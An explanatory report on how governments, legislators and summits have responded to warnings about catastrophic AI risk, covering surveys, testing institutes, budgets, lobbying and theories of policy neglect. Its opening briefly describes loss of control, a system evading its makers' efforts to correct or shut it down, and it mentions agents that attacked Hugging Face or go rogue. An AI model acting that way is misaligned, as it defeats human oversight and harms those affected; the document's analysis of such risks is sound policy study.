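# Institutional inattention to AI risk: how governments, businesses and universities have responded to warnings

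## What would taking AI risk seriously mean, and how far have governments done it?

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of that harm is familiar in kind, as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its software failed to identify the person. But institutions are accused of neglecting warnings about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital services or a permanent loss of human control. Governments, businesses and universities have heard such warnings for years, and most have done little in response. Whether that was negligent or sensible depends on how well founded the warnings are and on what an institution would have to do to take them seriously.

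Misuse is the easiest route to catastrophe to picture because it has a human culprit, such as a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen. In an accident, an AI system fails at a task on which lives depend. Most of the dispute is about loss of control, a stranger scenario in which a highly capable system pursues an aim its makers never intended and gets around their efforts to correct it or switch it off. This worry is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1949 that every degree of independence we give a machine is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry to a wide readership in 2014 with a book on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. More recent warnings focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems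 build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. People might then have no time to find the faults in one generation before the next arrives.

Many of the people who give these warnings build the technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

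Other researchers think concern about AI risk is premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning scientist, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Surveys show that experts are divided, so a minister who consults them will not get a single answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey of machine-learning authors in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, while the majority put it at 10% or lower. The paper's own survey found that the experts least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. That pattern would appear even if the doubters were right, because people who find a worry silly seldom study it.

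### Four stages of attention

A government that investigates a warning, finds the danger remote and turns to other business has still taken the warning seriously. Four stages of attention help show how far a government has gone: awareness, a place on the agenda, money and staff, and binding decisions.

Awareness means only that officials know of the risk and can speak about it, which they can do without the government having taken any other action. On 26 January 2026, for example, a British minister told the House of Lords that experts still debated how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (*Superintelligent AI*, in Hansard, the official record, 2026). Eight days later Lord Leong, also speaking for the government, told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard,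 2026).

An institution's agenda is the short list of problems its leaders are working on at a given time. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of lawmakers that controlling AI would be Britain's main goal during its year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, WSOC-TV (2026) reported.

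At the next stage, a government sets aside money and hires people to work on the risk. Britain did so in 2023, when it founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and advises ministers on what it finds.

The European Union has made binding rules on AI risk. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models to disclose information about them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk.

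A government may stop at one stage or go through the stages out of order. Britain was paying for an institute three years before its prime minister made the control of AI his main aim for the G20. AISI is well regarded but has no direct regulatory powers, as the news publication Transformer points out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### How to measure attention

Most attempts to measure government attention to AI begin by counting words. *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before and more than nine times the figure for 2016. This appears to be the latest such count, since the 2026 edition covers laws, witnesses and regulations instead. The count does not separate mentions of AI risk from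 other mentions of AI, so a member of parliament who praises AI for shortening hospital queues adds as much to the total as one who fears human extinction.

National AI strategies raise the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, but warns that its data show what governments have published, not what they have carried out. Most national AI strategies are plans to expand the development and use of AI.

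Hearings look like a more promising measure of attention, because legislative committees have little time and must choose how to spend it. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump after 2022 coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT. Between 2017 and 2025 the largest subjects were the general governance of AI, with 113 witnesses, and national security and defence, with 74. We can't tell from these categories whether anyone discussed catastrophic risk, and a hearing on defence may well be about buying more AI for the armed forces. The count is also of witnesses rather than sessions, so one hearing with many witnesses can count as much as several with few. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37% over the period, while that of academics fell from 26% to 15%.

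Laws and regulations are in a sense firmer evidence, but counting them does not show whether they restrict AI or promote it. American states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. But Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, one of the most prominent state measures of that year, limits the restrictions that government may place on people's use of computing power, including AI. Japan's 2025 AI law is meant to promote research and use. Stanford HAI's count of AI-related federal regulations in the United States rose steadily from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, even though 2025 was the year President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safe AI and turned federal policy toward deregulation.

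Budgets and staff numbers are harder to inflate with talk, but they too need to be sorted by purpose. The US government spent $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That total covers everything from defence to health, but as far as one can tell, the great majority went to using and developing the technology. Funding does not guarantee influence either. According to Transformer, the American testing body seems to have examined an Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, but the tests appear to have counted for little in the decision, which the president's advisers fought out among themselves.

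All of these measures draw on the public record, so a government that worried about AI in classified meetings and prepared in secret would score close to zero on every one.

### What officials know and believe

A direct way to measure officials' awareness would be to ask whether they agree with the sentence from May 2023, as pollsters have asked other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year. No published survey seems to have put it to national legislators or their staff.

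*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, one before the release of ChatGPT (524 officials, spring 2022) and one after (504 officials, May and June 2023). Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74%. The increase was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while Democrats went from 75% to 84%. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad.

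The officials were worried about AI, but mostly about harms other than catastrophe. Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. The closest harm to catastrophe in the survey's summary is war between great powers, and 24% answered "don't know" about it, one of the highest such rates in the survey. Only 30% said they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 52% said they would not, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. Local officials do not regulate frontier models, and a survey from mid-2023 is old for this subject, but it does show that politicians can be very concerned about AI even when they have barely encountered the question of catastrophic risk.

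A YouGov survey of British Members of Parliament that same summer, published as Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), had similar results. It found that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. It too concerned AI in general.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rough alternative to a survey of the US Congress. It used one language model to search the web for every member's public statements on AI and a second to score them. One score measured how seriously a member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and another measured concern about a threat to humanity's existence. The search found no substantial quotation about AI of any kind for 151 members. The post names 21 who seemed to take AGI seriously, but describes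 seven of them as caring mainly or only about losing a race to China. Counting how often members mention AI would miss this difference. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina and one of the seven, said that if America falls behind in that race, all other risks will seem tame. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore.

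The author checked the quotations in the post and a sample of the scores, but calls the scores noisy. Members who have said nothing in public may still have thought about the matter. The method does support the modest claim that, at the start of 2026, few members of Congress had spoken publicly of AI as a danger to humanity. These few came from both parties, though the most concerned were mostly Democrats.

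### Strategies and speeches in Africa

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, which raises the question of what attention to AI risk would look like for them. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan took up this question for Africa. They gathered 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (twelve according to their introduction) and of the Union.

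They read every document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and too mixed for automated text analysis. They rated each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and depth, meaning how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They also separated "proximate" safety, which covers problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from "structural" safety. Structural safety covers the concentration of power in a few states or firms, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. It is therefore broader than catastrophic risk, though it includes the fear of losing control of AI.

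On development the result was unanimous: all thirteen strategies, and the African Union's, rated "High". On safety they scattered.

| Rating for safety | National strategies (13 countries) | Speeches and statements (10 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
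| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia's strategy document scores well on safety but its leaders' speeches score badly, a difference that a survey of strategies alone would miss. The gap suggests that whoever drafted the strategy had a concern about safety that the politicians did not share or chose not to voice.

Even a high rating needs careful interpretation. Nigeria earned its rating with a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's strategy discusses labour displacement and the power of the large platforms. Iluobe and Selvan find that when these governments discuss safety, they almost always mean proximate safety, and that structural concerns "receive little attention". Their conclusion says these concerns receive no attention at all, but their own account of Morocco does not support this, since its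 government has stressed the dangers of advanced AI. They report no test of whether a second reader would have assigned the same ratings, and they left out some material because it had not been translated. The broad pattern would probably hold under a stricter method, since the gap between fourteen ratings of "High" for development and six of "Low" for safety is too wide to attribute to one reader's judgement. These are also the continent's more engaged governments, as most African states have no AI strategy to code.

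### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Summits show what heads of government are willing to discuss together in public, and the first in the series on AI was about catastrophic risk. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which dealt with misuse and loss of control in frontier models. The summit led to the creation of safety institutes in the United States and Britain. Participants also agreed to commission a scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI, which 96 experts led by Bengio delivered in 2025.

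According to Stanford HAI's 2025 chapter, the main promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was to create more AI safety institutes, with Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union each pledging one. The summit's title no longer included the word "safety", but the Bletchley programme continued in recognisable form.

The Paris meeting in February 2025 departed clearly from Bletchley. The French called it the AI Action Summit, and its declaration was about inclusive and ethical AI. Sixty countries signed, but the United States and Britain declined. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the gathering that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Catastrophic risk was hardly the declaration's theme, and Britain went on funding its institute, so the two refusals do not show opposition to work on that risk. India held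 the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

The summits' titles moved from safety to action and then to impact, and the hosts' spending shifted in the same direction. Stanford HAI lists France's €109 billion commitment to AI infrastructure and India's $1.25 billion pledge for AI among a wave of such investments. Summits cost little to hold, and their agendas follow the host's interests. Britain wanted to be the home of AI safety in 2023, while France and India wanted investment and a share of the technology. The change of emphasis between Bletchley and New Delhi therefore partly reflects the change of hosts. But the other participants still attended, and safety lost its place at the top of the agenda in less than two years. Burnham's plan for the G20 would make safety the leading subject again.

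### The testing institutes and their money

The institutes that came out of the Bletchley summit have lasted better than its agenda, though the American one has struggled. The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials explained dropping "safety" as a shift of focus toward innovation and standards, according to the trade publication MeriTalk in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and that institute kept growing.

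The American body receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), calculated in November that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. Transformer, writing while the American centre was still called CAISI, put the ratio at almost six to one and reported that AISI had more than three times the staff. The two outlets may have used different budget years. On either figure, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends a small fraction of what Britain spends on examining their products.

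In July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "can certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who asked him about it, has a bill that would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year, though he believes it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed the larger figure as an amendment in June but withdrew it on the grounds that nobody could yet know what the centre would require. The centre has support from both parties, but by July its funding had stood at $10 million for three fiscal years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

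The administration does fund AI for other purposes. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reported that the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion programme to speed up scientific research with AI, had already funded nearly 300 projects. The same sum would run the testing centre at its present size for 500 years. Research costs more than testing, so equal funding would not be expected, but a gap this large is a fair indication of how the government ranks the two.

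The centre's problems go beyond money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor left within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and the Associated Press wrote in November that staff now reported informally to an office there. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think that a team close to the president will carry more weight and may get a larger budget. Both could be right, because the centre could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. Outsiders will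 struggle to tell what has happened while its results stay unpublished.

Britain has meanwhile added to its lead. The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave AISI an additional £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* had reported four days earlier. British governments often spread such amounts over several years, so the figure may not be comparable with the American $10 million a year. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) go rogue, and £165 million for defences against AI-assisted biological threats, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). These are large sums for a danger that ministers were calling debatable in January. The government is still promoting AI's opportunities too, and gave a further £140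 million to a unit that backs British AI companies. HM Treasury's summary of the package, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), put keeping the country safe after unlocking AI's opportunities "in every postcode" and helping home-grown firms to grow.

### Binding rules

Governments have done little at the last stage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a March 2025 paper on international law, argues that existing rules deal piecemeal with separate harms, such as those to privacy, consumer safety or free expression, and do not treat AI as a threat to humanity's existence at all. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have since come closer to addressing that threat. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.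 Both measures oblige companies to look for serious dangers and tell others about them, but SB 53 leaves the decision to release a risky model with the company that built it.

The US federal government has moved in the other direction. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of advanced models to report to the government. That December, he signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, he asked the leading companies for restraint through a voluntary pact, but the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

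By the spring of 2026, Britain's Parliament had barely considered binding powers to address AI risk. An amendment that March proposed statutory powers for AI emergencies and a requirement for the government to report on their possible causes, including superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the campaign group's work with lawmakers, calls this the first time the UK Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, though the House of Commons had not yet debated the amendment when the post appeared. Eleven of the 650 MPs had sponsored it.

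## Why might a government underweight this risk?

A government underweights a risk when it gives the risk less thought, money or law than the evidence justifies. Political scientists and psychologists have described several ways in which sensible, honest people in government come to neglect a danger, and these could explain why governments have underweighted catastrophic AI risk, if they have. They developed most of these explanations by studying other subjects, including floods, federal budgets and waterfowl deaths. The evidence from AI policy consists mainly of politicians' statements, counts and sums of money, and it fits some of the explanations much better than others.

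### Attention is scarce

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a new source of information reduces the load on an organisation's leaders only if it absorbs more information than it passes on to them. A testing body such as AISI can do this for ministers, but another warning just gives them more to read.

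Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner's theory of disproportionate information processing, set out in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), is based on the scarcity of attention in government. A government's many agencies and committees can monitor many subjects at once, but its leaders can deal with only a few at a time. They ignore most signals, so a problem may grow for years without a response. When something finally makes it a priority, they react to the whole accumulated problem at once and often overreact.

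The best-known evidence comes from budgets. If a government responded in proportion to the many signals it receives each year, the yearly changes in its spending would roughly follow a bell curve, because the sum of many small independent influences tends towards that shape. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, examined changes in American federal spending since the late 1940s and found many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. True, Jones and Baumgartner (2006) write in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* that "stasis, rather than crisis, typically characterizes most policy areas".

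Scarce attention could produce this pattern, but so could rules that make laws hard to pass, since they would hold policy still until pressure became overwhelming. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017) argued that nobody had substantiated the link between the pattern and information processing, and tested it with news coverage and hearings in the US Congress. They found that an extra news story did more to produce hearings during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage of one subject, than in ordinary times. One would expect this result if legislators ignore a subject until coverage of it crosses some threshold.

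AI has followed a similar course in Congress, where the number of witnesses at AI hearings jumped after the release of ChatGPT. But in September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had publicly urged AI companies to slow down, the House had only four legislative days left before members left to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wondered whether his own AI bill would make progress "with everything going on right now", and several senators said that their party's policy lunch that day had not discussed AI regulation in depth (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). These legislators seem to have too much to do, though they may also be making excuses, since leaders who badly want a vote can usually find time to hold one.

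The theory is less useful for judging years when leaders do little about a risk. Leaders who ignore a growing danger behave the same way as leaders who rightly ignore a fad, and observers can distinguish the two only by what happens later.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why even a burst of attention may produce no law. He described three streams that run more or less separately: the problems people recognise, the policies specialists have ready, and politics (elections, the public mood and who holds office). A major change becomes likely when all three meet, and the opportunity soon passes.

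By the autumn of 2026 Washington had two of Kingdon's three streams. The attack on Hugging Face had given people a problem to point to, and there were plenty of proposals. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. But the political stream was missing. President Trump had called the alarm a "hoax", and neither party had united behind a bill. Kingdon's scheme describes this stalemate well, but he based it on interviews about health and transport policy, and one can nearly always name a missing stream after the event.

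### Prevention wins few votes

Voters in the United States do not seem to reward politicians who find time to prepare for natural disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote with the damage that floods, storms, earthquakes and fires had done there in the preceding three years, and with federal spending on relief and on preparedness. Relief is help after the event, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness includes flood defences, firefighter training and planning for hurricanes. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, while the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

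In simplified form, their equation was:

*vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's previous share + error*

The model uses the logarithm of one plus spending per person in dollars, which keeps a few huge payments from dominating. The county effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a place, and the year effect accounts for whatever affected the whole country that year, such as a recession. The coefficients b and c therefore measure whether the president's party did better in places where spending had risen more than elsewhere.

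Relief spending won votes. Increasing it from $1 to $10 a person raised the vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Voters were passing up disaster preparedness spending that saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in this spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and two cycles of preparedness cost $670 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within four years. The total rose to about $15 when they included later savings, discounting the future at 4% a year and assuming the protection wore out at 6% a year. The margin of error on the 0.105% means the $7.37 could be anything from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end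 is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably have returned less.

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that delayed benefits explain why voters don't reward spending on disaster preparedness, although a flood barrier may not be needed until after the politician who paid for it has left office. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term earned no more votes than the rest, and voters responded no more to big projects than to small ones. Who received the money mattered more. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it funded collective purposes such as clearing debris. The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters knew about the preparedness projects.

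If the same holds for AI, the prospects for prevention are poor, because the AI Security Institute doesn't pay individuals. Its work protects everyone or no one, and when it succeeds, the public sees nothing happen. The distinction between direct and collective payments also suggests that a government might earn little credit for responding competently to an AI disaster unless it compensated people individually.

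There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. Healy and Malhotra studied spending, whereas AI campaigners often want rules, which cost taxpayers little. Many American voters have also come to dislike AI, so politicians can win votes by opposing the industry. In the NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But people can see a data centre, and it may raise their electricity bills, so a politician can win votes by blocking one without making catastrophe any less likely.

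### Risks without precedent

CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a public lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, defines a tragedy of the uncommons as the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) takes its name from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking more until they ruin it for everyone. Societies often avoid that outcome because the catch shrinks year by year, people notice, and they learn to agree on limits. With rare catastrophes, societies have no series of smaller losses to learn from, and Wiener regards this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, as the best case for acting in advance.

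He suggests three causes of the neglect. One is that rare catastrophes leave people with no examples to recall. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people listen to lists of 39 names that mixed 19 famous people of one sex with 20 less famous people of the other. About four in five listeners thought there were more names of the sex with the famous people. They seem to have estimated how common something was by how easily examples came to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

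Another cause is numbness to large numbers. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Critics have objected to the survey's wording, which also presented all three numbers as tiny shares of the bird population. But if the result carries over to human deaths, a minister may feel about as much concern for a disaster that kills a million people as for one that kills everybody.

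Wiener's remaining cause is that the threat of legal liability is weakest for the worst outcomes. Companies take care to avoid ordinary accidents because they can expect to be sued for them. A large enough catastrophe, though, would leave no solvent company to sue and, at the extreme, no court to hear the case.

Psychologists ran these experiments on members of the public, using questions about names and birds, so they apply to ministers and AI only by analogy. Wiener predicts that the public will tend to worry more than experts about risks people have experienced, and less than experts about rare catastrophes. AI doesn't fit this neatly. Most American voters agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, while most machine-learning researchers in a large survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or lower. The two surveys measure different things, since agreeing with a statement doesn't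 commit a respondent to much, and someone who puts the chance at 5% may well agree with it too. Even so, the results hardly show a complacent public and experts united in worry.

AI is also an unusual case for the availability heuristic. Films have shown machines turning on their makers for decades, so people can easily picture the danger. But they picture it as science fiction, which may make an official more reluctant to raise it in a meeting.

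### Dependence on the companies

To act on a warning about a model, an official has to know what the model can do. The developer knows most about that, so the official needs either expert colleagues or the developer's help. Congress gave up some of its own expertise in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology for more than two decades. The companies, meanwhile, have many lobbyists who can explain the technology to officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

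Republican leaders have been content to let the industry propose its own rules first. Thom Tillis, a senator who rejected Trump's word "hoax", told reporters that the companies should set up "a kind of Manhattan Project" to decide how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then turn some of the results into law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted lawmakers to meet the leading executives.

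It is less obvious that this dependence makes a government underweight catastrophic risk. The heads of the companies have been among the loudest people to warn of it, and a government that simply believed them would be more worried than the American government is. The more serious problem is that an official without independent knowledge cannot tell an honest warning from a sales pitch or a bid for rules that smaller competitors could not afford, and can therefore easily dismiss it. Johnson called the industry's fears about the end of humanity overstated. Outsiders have trouble checking that judgement while the government does not publish its own test results.

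Britain offers a rough comparison. It has a much larger testing institute, and AI risk is also higher on its government's agenda. In-house experts may keep ministers' attention on a risk, but it is just as possible that ministers funded the experts because they already cared about the risk.

### The race with China

Wiener, who argues for precaution, also warns that a measure against one catastrophic risk can make another worse. The most common argument in Washington against restricting AI takes this form. In September 2026 Johnson told reporters that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development, because "we will lose our edge to China". He made a similar argument against an emergency session of Congress. Trump also treats AI as a contest that America must not lose.

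The reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose America and China would each prefer that both slow down rather than that both race. If China slows down, America can gain a lead by pressing on, and if China presses on, America has to do the same to avoid falling behind. Pressing on looks better in either case. Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so both countries race and get the outcome they like less.

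AI has this structure only if the race is worth winning. A system that escaped its makers' control might ruin the winner as much as the loser, and in that case each country would have a reason to slow down whatever the other did. People who use the argument have therefore usually already concluded, as Johnson has, that loss of control is unlikely. The argument is also much stronger against a moratorium than against compulsory testing or incident reports, which would delay a developer far less.

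Unlike most causes of neglect, the race with China makes politicians pay more attention to AI, but it directs that attention to a different danger, that of losing the race. At the start of 2026, a third of the members of Congress who seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously were focused on that danger. The main evidence for this explanation is what politicians say, and it comes from AI policy itself rather than another field. But their stated reasons are not always their real ones. A legislator who opposes regulation on principle, or who doesn't want to cross the president, will find China a convenient reason to give.

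### Lobbying and campaign money

Clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). At that rate, Meta's lobbying spending over about five months equals the annual budget of the American testing centre.

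The specialist AI firms spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. POGO put the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) calculates a total of only $5.79 million from the three companies' filings and attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

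Some of the companies asked for more oversight, but these totals don't show what each company lobbied for. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI discussed frameworks for safety oversight with officials, as well as antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The midterm elections showed how much Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

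Two rival funding groups spent heavily on those elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million, some of it from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won. Leading the Future claimed 41 wins out of 48, but it had put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway.

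Their most expensive direct fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost. The result may have frightened other legislators, but it also mobilised Leading the Future's opponents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the group after OpenAI employees protested. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by the end of October the industry's political committees were changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

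Donations also don't guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear political spending.

Even if both sides spent the same amount, opponents of a bill would have an advantage. A bill has to pass the House, get 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate in most cases, and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents can stop it at any of these steps, so money that wins over a few legislators helps them more than it helps supporters.

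The timing of the spending suggests that money explains only part of the neglect. Nvidia is now one of the larger spenders, but its federal lobbying cost only $640,000 in 2024, compared with $6 million in 2025. Companies began spending on this scale after politicians had taken an interest in AI, and largely in response to that interest. The money therefore cannot be the main reason why so few officials thought about catastrophic risk in 2015 or 2020. It better explains why binding rules did not follow once AI reached the agenda. A good test would compare the votes of legislators who received the money with those of similar legislators who did not, but Congress has held too few votes on catastrophic AI risk for that.

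### Costs now, benefits later and elsewhere

A country that restrains its AI companies bears the burden itself, and immediately. If the policy averts a catastrophe, the benefit comes later and goes to the whole world, including countries that did nothing, so every government has some reason to wait for another to act.

It is hard for voters to see the benefit of reducing a risk, even when the policy is excellent value for money. Suppose a British government can spend £100 million a year on a programme that cuts the yearly chance of a £500 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%.

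| Invented example | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe each year | 1% | 0.8% |
| Expected loss each year | £5 billion | £4 billion |
| Chance of a four-year term without catastrophe | 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1% | 0.992⁴ ≈ 96.8% |

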